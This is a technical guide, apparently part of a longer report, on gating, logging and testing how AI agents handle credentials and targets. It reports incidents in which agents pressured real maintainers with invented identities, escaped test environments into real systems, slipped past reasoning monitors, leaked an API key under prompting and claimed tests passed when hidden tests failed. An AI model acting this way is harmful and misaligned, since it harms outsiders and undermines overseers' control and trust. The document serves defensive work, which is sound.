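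Verified-user programmes let security professionals do work that a provider's filters would otherwise block, which is useful because defenders need to run many of the same tests as attackers. But they verify the person without verifying the target. Developers trusted AISI, a government institute, enough to let it switch off their filters, and agents in its tests still acted against people and organisations outside the exercise. A provider should therefore ask even verified users for a target record when the work involves a live system.

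### When the target is a person

Names identify people even less reliably than they identify servers. A company may have two employees called Maria Silva, and an email program may fill in the wrong one's address. The record should hold a staff number and a full email address, and the harness should compare the message's address with the record just before sending. If the address is a mailing list, the harness should look up its members first, because one approved address could reach 400 people.

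Permission to work on a system doesn't extend to the people who maintain it. In the most serious case AISI describes, an agent was supposed to attack a simulated network, but it researched the maintainers of a public software project who had no connection to that network. It invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

A company can authorise a test of whether its own staff would fall for a fraudulent message. The record should list the work addresses in the test, the approved message and the dates, and leave out private accounts and family members. The company's approval doesn't cover anyone outside it, so the harness should block messages to outsiders unless they or their employer have agreed. If a user first asks for a message to "an employee" and later adds a real name, that name is a new target and needs its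 own entry in the record before the agent writes a version addressed to that person.

### The production hostname

In the running example, the harness compares the line the user pasted with the record for the sales report.

| Field | Record | Pasted line | Match? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host | `staging-db.example` | `prod-db.example` | No |
| Port | `5432` | `5432` | Yes |
| Database | `sales` | `sales` | Yes |
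| Account | `report_tmp_0142` | `sales_admin` | No |

The database has the same name on both servers, just as the fictional company shared its name with a real one. An agent looking for "the sales database" would find it on either server, and the pasted password would probably let it in. The harness checks the hostname before trying the password, stops because it doesn't match the approved one, and shows the user this message: "This job is approved for `staging-db.example`. The line you pasted is for `prod-db.example`, which holds live customer data."

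If the user pasted the wrong line, that message is probably enough, and the job continues on staging. If the user did want live data, the production database team has to approve a separate record, because the staging approval doesn't cover production. If staging is down and the production team doesn't answer, the agent stops and the report is late.

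## What to log and who may read it

After the harness stops the pasted line, the production database team will want to know whether the password reached the model and whether anyone has used `sales_admin` from an agent session before. They can find both answers in a log, but if the log contains the pasted line itself, everyone who can read the log can also log in to production. Investigators need to know which credential someone used and on which target, and they can learn that without seeing the password.

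### What Okta's support files contained

In 2023, Okta, which runs login services for other companies, had trouble with both what its support files contained and who could read them. When a customer reported a fault, Okta's support staff asked for a HAR file, a recording of what the customer's browser had sent and received. Okta (2023) acknowledged in its first advisory that these files can contain cookies and session tokens, which an attacker can use to impersonate the customer. The customers were in much the same position as a developer who pastes a failing API call, including its key, into a chat.

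An attacker had access to files in Okta's support system from 28 September to 17 October. According to Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, the files belonged to 134 customers, and the attacker used tokens from them to take over sessions at five of those customers. The attacker got in with a service account's password, which an employee had saved in a personal Google account.

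Okta had logs of the thefts, but for 14 days its investigators searched them for the wrong event. They looked for the one recorded when someone opens a file from a support case, but the attacker had gone straight to the Files tab, which produces a different event with a different ID. Okta found the right entries only after BeyondTrust, one of the affected customers, supplied a suspicious IP address. Two days later, Okta noticed that the attacker's final hours were missing from the logs, and it found more stolen files when it repeated the query. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* also describes how staff recreated the attacker's reports by hand and discovered that the attacker had downloaded a report of names and email addresses.

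The same gap could easily appear in an agent's log. An agent can open `.env` with the harness's file tool or print it with a shell command, and an investigator who searches for only one will miss the other. The harness should record both as the same kind of event, under the same file name.

### A log entry, field by field

Here is what the harness might record when it blocks the paste in the running example. All the values are invented.

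| Field | Value | What it tells an investigator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | `2026-12-07T14:03:12Z` | The order of events across several machines |
| Session | `s-48213` | Which transcript to open |
| Person responsible | `employee-2208` | Whom to ask about the paste |
| Credential identifier | `fp3:9b1e6c0fd2a7485e` | Whether the same password appears elsewhere |
| Route of entry | User message | Which gate caught it, and which gates it never reached |
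| Target | `prod-db.example`, port `5432`, database `sales`, account `sales_admin` | What the login would have opened |
| Requested operation | Log in | What the session was about to do |
| Decision | Block | Whether the gate worked |
| Rule applied | `target-must-match`, version 12 | Why it blocked, even if someone has since changed the rule |
| Approver | None | Whether anyone had given permission |
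| Outcome | Message withheld from the model, no connection opened | Whether anyone needs to change the password urgently |

When the agent later runs its query on staging, the new entry lists the credential as `report_tmp_0142`, the decision as "allow" and the approver as the staging team's on-call lead. It records the outcome as "30 rows returned" but omits the rows themselves.

No field may hold a secret, but four of them need active protection because they tend to attract one:

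- **Credential identifier:** a developer may use the first few characters of the password as a convenient label.
- **Target:** the compact form of a connection string has the password in the middle of the address.
- **Requested operation:** a full database command may include `PGPASSWORD=` and the value.
- **Outcome:** error messages often repeat the input that caused them.

*MCP08:2025* (2025), from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, gives a shorter list for agent logs: the time, agent, session, tool, parameters, a summary of the response and, where applicable, the user. A password is most likely to turn up in the parameters or the response summary. The list leaves out the decision, the rule and the approver, so someone reading the log could see that an agent had logged in to production but not whether anyone had allowed it. The fields may change because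 the list is part of OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, which is still in beta.

The UK Home Office's *Securing application logging* warns developers about logging whole objects, because secrets can get into the log along with the useful parts. A harness that builds each entry from a fixed list of fields is safer than one that saves the tool call and tries to remove the secrets afterward.

Many companies probably couldn't fill in an entry like this one. 1Password, which sells password management and is building a credential broker, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that 40% of developers gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets. Among developers who use agents, 33% said their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to non-human accounts with too much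 access. These figures are self-reported, and 1Password has a commercial interest in the problem. The article's only evidence on audit trails is one network administrator's account of an outage in which an agent had been using an expired credential. The cause took a long time to find because audit trails for non-human accounts were "basically nonexistent".

Respondents also disagreed about who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. 1Password's Jason Meller thinks it should be whoever authorised the agent's access, regardless of who typed the prompt. That rule is reasonable for the successful query on staging, but nobody authorised the pasted password, so questions about it should go to the person who pasted it. The log should record the user and the approver separately so that people can decide who is to blame.

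Even a complete log is less useful when accounts are shared, which is another reason to use temporary ones. Only one job should ever use `report_tmp_0142`, so if the database's own log shows activity on that account after the job has ended, something is wrong.

### Recognising a secret without storing it

If the credential is in the company's vault, its name there is the best identifier to log, because nobody can work out the credential's value from an unrelated name. OWASP's *Application Logging Vocabulary Cheat Sheet* similarly uses a token ID in its sample entry for a revoked token, and it defines a separate critical event for any later attempt to use that token.

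If a pasted password is not in the vault, the harness can calculate a fingerprint for it with a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, so two entries with the same fingerprint almost certainly refer to the same password. There is no practical way to run the function backwards.

If a secret is easy to guess, an attacker can recover it from its hash without reversing the hash. A six-digit code has only one million possible values, so someone who steals the log can hash them all on a laptop in about a second and see which result matches the entry.

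A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation. The standard method is called HMAC:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ a) ‖ H((K ⊕ b) ‖ m))

Here *m* is the code, *K* is the key, padded to a fixed length, and *H* is an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256. The values *a* and *b* are public constants, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. An attacker without *K* can't calculate the fingerprint of a guessed code, and so can't check guesses against the log. Guessing a random 256-bit key would mean searching about 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

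| What the log holds for a six-digit code | What an attacker has to try |
| --- | --- |
| Plain hash | At most 1,000,000 codes, in about a second |
| Plain hash with a random value (a salt) stored next to it | At most 1,000,000 codes for each entry |
| Deliberately slow hash, at a tenth of a second per guess | At most 1,000,000 codes, in about 28 hours on one processor |
| The last four digits, with the others masked | 100 codes |
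| Keyed hash, key still secret | About 10⁷⁷ keys |
| Keyed hash, key leaked | At most 1,000,000 codes, in a few seconds |

A random salt also defeats the purpose of the fingerprint, because the same code would look different in every entry.

Most six-digit login codes expire within minutes, so recovering one from last week's log would do little harm. Ordinary passwords are a greater risk. At the same speed, an attacker with a list of 100 million common passwords could try them all against a plain hash in under two minutes.

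*Log Content*, from version 4 of OWASP's application verification standard, bans credentials from logs and permits session tokens only in an irreversible, hashed form. *V16*, the logging chapter of version 5, also permits tokens with all or part of the value masked. Those options are fine for session tokens, which are usually long and random. A token with 128 random bits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so even a plain hash is safe. But a harness often can't distinguish a random token from a PIN, so it should use a keyed hash for every string it catches.

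Several details can spoil the fingerprints:

- **Encoding:** the compact form of a connection string writes `@` as `%40`. The harness has to decode the password before hashing it, or the same password will have two fingerprints.
- **Length:** the sample entry keeps 16 characters of the hash. With only 8, a log of 10,000 different secrets would have about a 1.2% chance that some pair shared a fingerprint. With 16, the chance is below one in 100 billion.
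- **Changing the key:** fingerprints made with different keys don't match. The `fp3` in the sample means key number three, and the company should keep old keys for as long as it keeps the logs that used them.
- **Guessing through the harness:** a user who can read the log could paste guesses into a session and wait for a matching fingerprint. Users who can paste text shouldn't be able to read fingerprints, and the harness should limit how many it makes per session.

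The key belongs in a small service that returns only fingerprints. If the key is stored next to the logs, anyone who steals both can guess the original values as easily as with a plain hash.

### Storing the log where the agent can't change it

The harness should redact each entry before writing it, using the same scanner it uses on replies. OWASP's agent guidance recommends this, along with append-only or write-once storage, which stops anyone from altering old entries. Write-once storage makes redaction more important than the guidance makes clear, because nobody can remove a password the scanner misses until the retention period ends. Until then, the company can only change the password and restrict who reads that part of the log.

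One way to reduce the risk is to put only the fixed fields in write-once storage and keep transcripts, which are full of free text, in storage that allows deletion. The session number links the two.

Secrets are better left out of the log. The same guidance suggests encrypting them in their own fields, but anyone with the decryption key can still read an encrypted password, and the fingerprint already gives investigators what they need.

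The transcript that Claude Code saves on the user's machine can't serve as the official record, because it is a plaintext file that an agent with a shell may be able to edit. The harness should send each entry to a separate machine immediately. OWASP's *Implement Security Logging and Monitoring* recommends a central, secure logging service. The four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems don't show that agents tamper with logs, since Anthropic found that the models never tried to conceal evidence of their actions. But separate storage is cheap, and it also protects the log from an attacker who has taken over the machine.

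OWASP's agent guidance suggests applying HMAC or SHA-256 to the log files to detect tampering. HMAC is the better choice here too, because someone who can rewrite a log file and its plain hash can calculate a new hash, but would need the key to calculate a new HMAC.

### Separate roles for reading and administering

OWASP recommends separating everyday monitoring from security investigations, and requiring two people to authorise any deletion or change to retention. A company could divide the access like this:

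| Who | Can | Can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Do nothing with the log | Read, add or change entries |
| Harness | Add entries | Read or change them afterwards |
| On-call engineer | Read times, sessions, decisions, rules and outcomes | Read fingerprints or transcripts |
| Investigator | Read full entries and transcripts for an open case | Change or delete anything |
| Log administrator | Manage storage and backups | Read entries, or delete them alone |

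The last row works only if the company encrypts the entries with a key that the administrator doesn't have. In a small team, one person may have to fill several of these roles, but deletion is the one to keep separate because a wrongly deleted log can't be recovered.

The company also needs to record who reads the log, when, under which case number, what they searched for and how many entries came back. An investigator who wants to know where `sales_admin`'s password has appeared may type the password into the search box, which saves it in the search history. To prevent this leak, the search tool should first turn the password into a fingerprint and record only the fingerprint.

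NIST's *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) lists decisions for organisations to make. It tells them to determine whether a log might capture passwords, private keys or access tokens, even inadvertently. It also tells them to decide who should read logs directly and who should use a read-only interface, how to log access to the logs, and what to do when sensitive information in a log leaks. The guide deliberately avoids recommending details because needs vary so much. It is still a draft, and according to NIST's *Log Management* (2021), a web page last updated in November 2025, the agency is still working through public comments.

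The draft's most useful caution is that recording more isn't necessarily better. It accepts as legitimate that some organisations save nearly everything for a short time in case they need it, putting security ahead of cost and convenience. With agents, saving nearly everything also creates a security risk, because most stray passwords are in the transcripts. OWASP warns about the opposite mistake of suppressing too much of the log to protect privacy when redaction would have been enough.

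### How Anthropic searched its transcripts

Anthropic's investigation of its four incidents is probably the best illustration of what stored records make possible. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. To disclose its findings quickly, it relied on AI agents to look for relevant material, and they found three incidents.

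The search missed a set of transcripts from sessions that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while gathering records to share with METR, an AI safety research organisation it had asked to investigate independently. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The evidence still existed, but the first search had not covered it, much as Okta's investigators had looked at the wrong kind of event.

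Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many, largely from its own testing and training. It worked in two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses.
2. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged, or about 1.9% of the total.

The second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. It could still have missed some, because the first scan might not flag a transcript without an obvious address, and a model might misjudge one that was flagged. Finding all four known cases again is reassuring, but it's a small test.

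The first scan worked only because the transcripts still contained addresses. A harness that masked every hostname and IP address along with the passwords would have left little to search for. The log should therefore keep targets readable, or at least replace each one with a consistent placeholder that an investigator can look up.

The log should also rely on what the harness observed rather than on the agent's explanation. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated. A logged destination of `pypi.org`, the real software registry, would have been harder to dismiss as simulated.

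The fourth incident took about seven months to find. A 30-day clean-up, like Claude Code's default for local transcripts, would have deleted the record of it in February or early March. OWASP's vocabulary page cites a 2020 IBM report in which companies took around 200 days on average to identify a breach, so Anthropic's delay wasn't unusual. OWASP notes that the payment card industry's standard requires at least a year of logs.

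A year therefore seems a sensible starting point for keeping the fixed fields, which take little space and hold no secrets. Transcripts are a harder decision because they are the most useful evidence but also the most dangerous to leak. A company could keep masked transcripts for a year and unmasked ones, if it needs them at all, for a few days. It also needs a way to suspend deletion when an investigation starts, or it may delete the evidence while people are still arranging access to it.

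### Three weeks on METR's key

METR had a leak in March 2026. According to METR (2026), a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine, with a dashboard that was supposed to require a Google login. A flaw in the dashboard's AI-written code silently disabled the login, leaving the system open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and prompted an agent into revealing its API key.

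The attacker used the key for about three weeks and consumed credits with a commercial value of roughly $600,000. METR did not lose that money, because the model's developer had provided the credits for free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR believes the attacker accessed no sensitive information.

A broker on a separate machine would have prevented the theft of the key, because the agent would have had no key to reveal. But the attacker had also added an SSH key, which allows remote logins, to keep access to the researcher's machine. Even with a broker, the attacker could have kept using the agents there to run up charges until METR stopped the machine.

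The three weeks are more relevant to logging. METR runs large evaluations, so heavy use and odd errors were normal, and staff had learned to ignore them. Its internal dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to everyone. The credits were free, so METR received no bill, and it couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, extended its logs of database queries and API use, and worked to remove meaningless alerts.

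In a separate incident in May, a bug in the database queries of METR's public viewer for agent transcripts made unpublished evaluation data accessible. The database was supposed to hold only material from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive data had been added by accident. An outside researcher reported the bug. Attackers had probed the same endpoint, though METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw. METR now keeps its public services separate from its internal systems, so a similar bug in the viewer would not expose transcripts that someone had put in the internal database by mistake.

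Removing pointless alerts may have been METR's most useful change, because people ignore frequent warnings just as they click through frequent permission prompts. For the sales report, the harness should alert the production team if the fingerprint of `sales_admin`'s password appears in a second session, or if the database records a login to that account from a machine that runs agents. The harness doesn't need to alert anyone each time it blocks a paste.

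## Testing the controls and responding when a secret gets through

A log that shows no leaks may mean that the gates work, or that nothing has tested them yet. To find out, a team can plant a harmless credential, cause an obstacle and see where the credential ends up. Even good gates miss some secrets, so the team also needs a response it can carry out within minutes.

### One test for each route of entry

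| Route | What the tester sets up | The test fails if | What must still work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user supplies it | Staging rejects the login, and the tester pastes a connection string with a planted password | The password reaches the model | The tester sends the same line without the password, and the model receives it |
| The agent searches for it | The job's token has expired, and a planted login for another account is in a file the task doesn't mention | The login reaches the model or a request | The agent reads an ordinary settings file in the same folder |
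| A tool prints it | A script prints a planted token and then fails | The token reaches the model, the screen or the log | The model receives the rest of the output, including the error |
| The agent infers a target | The named machine is missing, but one with a similar name exists | A command reaches the similar machine | The same command works on the named machine once it is back |
| A document supplies it | An old setup guide contains a planted key and an outdated address | The key reaches the model, or the agent connects to the old address | The agent connects to the address in the target record |
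| A user adds a victim | The tester asks for a general fraudulent message, then adds an invented person's name | The agent writes or sends a version for that person | The agent sends an approved message to a test mailbox listed in the record |

After each run, the tester searches for the planted value in the text sent to the model, the agent's requests, the screen and the logs, and records each result separately. The search has to include encoded and split copies. A value found only in the logs got past their redaction, while one found in the text sent to the model got past the first gate, and the agent may have copied it anywhere.

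Values planted for a test should look like the company's real credentials, because a scanner may skip an obvious example such as `FAKE-PASSWORD-0000` and the model may detect that it is in a test. At least one should be an ordinary word, because scanners often miss those. If each location gets its own value, the tester can tell which location a leaked value came from.

Planting values in awkward places also helps. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article sponsored by GitGuardian, describes a test in which the company put nine credentials in a simulated code repository. Some were in configuration files, others on side branches or in old versions of files. In every run where the agent investigated the repository, it found eight of the nine. It started looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials. The model declined to use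 what it found, so the test measured only discovery.

Someone has to check that the test environment is sealed. In November 2026, the developer platform WorkOS confirmed that a researcher's agent had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into one of its internal sales applications. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) explains that the agent was running ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated security testing, and had contacted WorkOS unintentionally. WorkOS acknowledged it was slow to detect the breach. A planted login should therefore work only on a mock service inside the sealed environment, and the tester should remove any real credentials before the test.

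### Checking that a safe result isn't a broken system

A system that can't complete its task may also leak nothing, as with the failed FRED login, so a run should count as clean only if the planted value stayed where it was and the permitted action worked.

Each test should pair a forbidden action with a permitted one that is as similar as possible. A scanner that blocked every message containing `host=` would stop the pasted password, but it would also block the same line with the password removed. Testing both lines would reveal this fault.

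The tester also needs to check the test by running each case a few times with the gate off. The planted value should turn up in those runs. If it doesn't, the agent may never have opened the file, or the search may be broken, so a clean result with the gate on means very little.

### What counts as evidence

An agent's own account of a run isn't enough to establish whether it used a secret. In 11 of the 36 coding steps that Codex CLI took with Dhuri's rules file, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although fewer than half of the study's hidden tests passed. The agent wasn't necessarily making this up, because the tests it had written did pass. An agent that reports "I didn't use the password" could also be honestly mistaken.

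Dhuri took every result from records the agents couldn't change, such as the mock service's request log. For a credential test, the tester needs a copy of the text sent to the model, captured outside the agent's machine, along with the service's login records and a screen recording. The agent's messages are still worth keeping as claims to check against those records.

The agent shouldn't be able to see the test equipment either. In three OpenCode runs in Dhuri's study, the agent listed the programs running in its container, and in one of those runs it saw the gate's process. An agent may behave differently if it knows about the gate.

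The tester should also record which model ran. Dhuri planned to use a particular model for Codex CLI, but the run command left out the model setting, so Codex CLI used its default. Gemini CLI sometimes used two models in a single step.

### How many clean runs are enough

If a secret gets through in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

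(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 15 clean runs, this gives 18%, meaning that a system that leaks in 18% of runs would still produce 15 clean runs in a row about one time in 20. A common shortcut, 3/*n*, gives 20%.

| Clean runs, no leaks | Leak rate that is still possible |
| --- | --- |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To find how many runs are needed to support a rate below 1%, the tester solves 0.99ⁿ = 0.05, which gives 298.07, or 299 runs after rounding up. Dhuri had only 15 runs per condition in the boundary tests and had decided in advance not to issue a verdict on fewer than 20 observations.

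Only runs that give the gate something to stop should count. If the agent opens the file with the planted login in half the runs, the tester needs about 600 runs to get 299 useful ones. A team testing only the gate can skip the model and send text straight to the scanner, which is much faster. But sending the same text 299 times amounts to one test, because a scanner with fixed rules returns the same result each time. The texts have to be a random sample of what the team's agents handle.

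A plan that tolerates one leak needs 473 runs to support the same claim. The team has to choose this plan before it starts, since adding runs after a leak until the figure looks acceptable would bias the result. It usually makes more sense to fix the fault and restart the count, because the earlier runs didn't test the repaired system.

Combining results from the routes can also mislead. Fifty clean runs on each of the six routes make 300, enough to put the average leak rate below 1%, but any single route could still leak up to 5.8% of the time.

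A set of varied one-off probes, like the 16 that Kenney and colleagues ran, can't support a figure like this. The formula assumes repeated trials of the same kind of event. A check of environment variables and a check of a cloud login service can fail for unrelated reasons, and the researchers chose both instead of sampling them from real use. Sixteen passes show that those 16 paths were closed when tested. Such probes are still a good place to start, because a single failure reveals a hole.

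Even at a true rate of 1%, a team whose agents encounter 20 secrets a week would leak about ten a year. Someone who deliberately looks for the weak cases would succeed more than 1% of the time.

### How long leaked credentials keep working

GitGuardian rechecks old leaks every year. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 64% of the secrets from public GitHub code that it confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Nearly 70% had still worked a year earlier, so fewer than one in ten of those stopped working during that year. GitGuardian also reports that 77% of secrets from 2025 still worked.

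The sample leaves out secrets that had already stopped working when GitGuardian found them, so the share for all leaked secrets must be lower. But GitGuardian emails people when it finds a secret in their public code, and it sent 2.5 million of these alerts in 2025, so many owners have probably been warned and not acted.

Attackers can be much faster. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes an AI agent that searched GitHub for leaked credentials and found one that worked. The agent began taking data from Azure Key Vault, which stores a company's secrets, five minutes after the search began. A batch of its requests failed along the way, but according to Help Net Security, it corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

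The five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out. Some reports link the case to ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. The five minutes also began with the search, not the leak, and the credential could have been public for years by then. Still, the owner of a leaked credential can't know when the next search will start.

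### The response, in order

1. The harness stops the session, along with any background jobs the agent started, and keeps the transcript.
2. The credential's owner revokes it, which makes it stop working, or rotates it, which also provides a replacement.
3. The owner checks the provider's access records for anything done with the credential.
4. The team finds the copies and removes them.
5. The owner puts the replacement in the vault or broker, never in the chat.
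6. Someone repairs whatever caused the obstacle.

Stopping the session comes first because it should take only seconds and prevents further copies. If it takes longer, the owner should revoke the credential in the meantime.

Revoking a leaked secret should come before deleting it, because deleting one copy leaves the others usable, and even the deleted text may survive. In another Microsoft investigation, an employee had posted an application's secret in a public GitHub issue and then edited the post. Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure* reports that the secret was still readable in the edit history. Attackers later used that application's identity and a second identity to delete most of the storage accounts they targeted, in about seven minutes. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* adds that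 Microsoft couldn't confirm whether the attackers had got in through the post.

GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* likewise advises revoking or rotating a secret first, and suggests this may be all a team needs to do. One risk of rewriting a repository's history is that a colleague with an older copy can easily put the secret back by merging and uploading it. *Remediate leaked secrets*, by HashiCorp, which makes a widely used vault, also puts rotation before any change to the code.

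Changing a password may not end access that someone has already gained with it. On 17 November 2026, attackers published two versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, that stole credentials from developers' machines. The malicious code also tried to obtain new access tokens from cloud services. The security company StepSecurity warns in Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) that rotating stored secrets doesn't cancel tokens a service has already issued. StepSecurity had no confirmation that the code obtained any tokens. After replacing an exposed secret, its owner should therefore also end open sessions and revoke related tokens.

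A login with a valid credential looks normal, so alerts for failed logins won't catch it. The owner should check the access records for unfamiliar addresses and unusual volumes of data. They should also look for new keys, accounts or permissions, which would let an intruder back in after the credential is rotated. The search should start from the earliest time the credential could have leaked, which may be long before anyone noticed. If the records don't go back that far, the owner can't rule out earlier use.

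**Finding copies of the secret.** GitGuardian analysed data that malware had collected from 6,943 machines in the Shai-Hulud 2 attack. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including shell settings, build outputs and tool caches. About 28% of the incidents GitGuardian sees start outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira. MCP configuration files are also worth checking, since PostgreSQL connection strings made up 14% of the valid secrets GitGuardian found in them.

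Some detection tools test whether a secret still works and rank the working ones first. GitGuardian found that 46% of critical secrets have no such test, often because they are plain passwords or private keys. A missing "valid" label is therefore no reason to ignore a database password.

The team should repair the original login, because if it stays broken, someone will probably paste in another password. HashiCorp's *Manage leaked secrets* makes the general point that developers bypass security controls when secure access is too difficult. The team should also add the leak to its test plan, using a planted value in place of the real secret.

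### When rotation would break a live service

GitGuardian says so many old secrets still work because teams are afraid that rotating them will cause an outage. Its *What to do if you expose a secret* allows for this risk by telling readers not to revoke anything until they know what will break, whereas GitHub and HashiCorp recommend acting at once.

How quickly to disable an exposed credential depends on who could have it and what it gives access to. If it is public, or the access records show a login nobody can explain, disabling it immediately is usually better, even if that causes an outage. If it reached only a private session and there is no sign of misuse, a short delay is reasonable as long as somebody sets a deadline.

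Doppler (2026), which sells secret management software, recommends an overlap window for rotation. The team issues a new credential, moves every service to it, confirms that they work, and then revokes the old one. A PostgreSQL account can have only one password, so the team has to create a second account for the overlap. Programs that keep their own copy of the password need a restart to pick up the new one, so rotation is easier when programs fetch it from a vault each time they connect.

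The old credential still works during the overlap, so the team should limit it straight away by removing rights that the service doesn't need and accepting logins only from the service's own machines. If the leaked copy is in a public repository, GitGuardian's *Leaks remediation* suggests making the repository private as a temporary measure until the owner can revoke the credential.

### A timed response to the production password

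In the running example, suppose the scanner has crashed, the harness is letting messages through unscanned, and the pasted password reaches the model. The production team can't simply change the password, because the company's invoicing program also logs in as `sales_admin`.

| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 14:03 | The user pastes the line. The agent tries to log in to `prod-db.example`, but the target check refuses and alerts the production team. |
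| 14:04 | The harness stops the session and keeps the transcript. |
| 14:07 | The production team limits `sales_admin` to logins from the invoicing server and closes its connections from anywhere else. |
| 14:15 | The team creates `invoice_writer`, with only the rights that invoicing needs, and stores its password in the vault. |
| 14:25 | The invoicing program restarts with the new account and produces a test invoice. |
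| 14:31 | The team disables `sales_admin` and closes its remaining connections. It tries the old password, and the database refuses it. |
| 14:40 | The team starts checking the database's login records. |
| 15:10 | The user and the security team remove the copies, starting with the old notes. |
| 15:20 | The agent finishes the report in a new session, through the `staging-sales-read` connection. |
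| Next day | The staging team finds out why `report_reader` stopped working. The harness team makes the harness block messages whenever the scanner is down, and adds a crashed scanner to the test plan. |

For four minutes after the paste, the password could work from any machine that could reach the server, and for another 24 minutes it could work only from the invoicing server. At 14:31, the team needs both results, because if the password is refused and the invoice also fails, the database could be down.

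The password came from old notes that other people may have read, so the login records matter more than those four minutes. The team searches the records back to the date of the notes, or as far as they go. If it finds a login to `sales_admin` that nobody can explain, it treats the sales data as exposed and checks what that session read or changed. If the team had found such a login at 14:07, it should have disabled the account immediately, even though this would have stopped invoicing.
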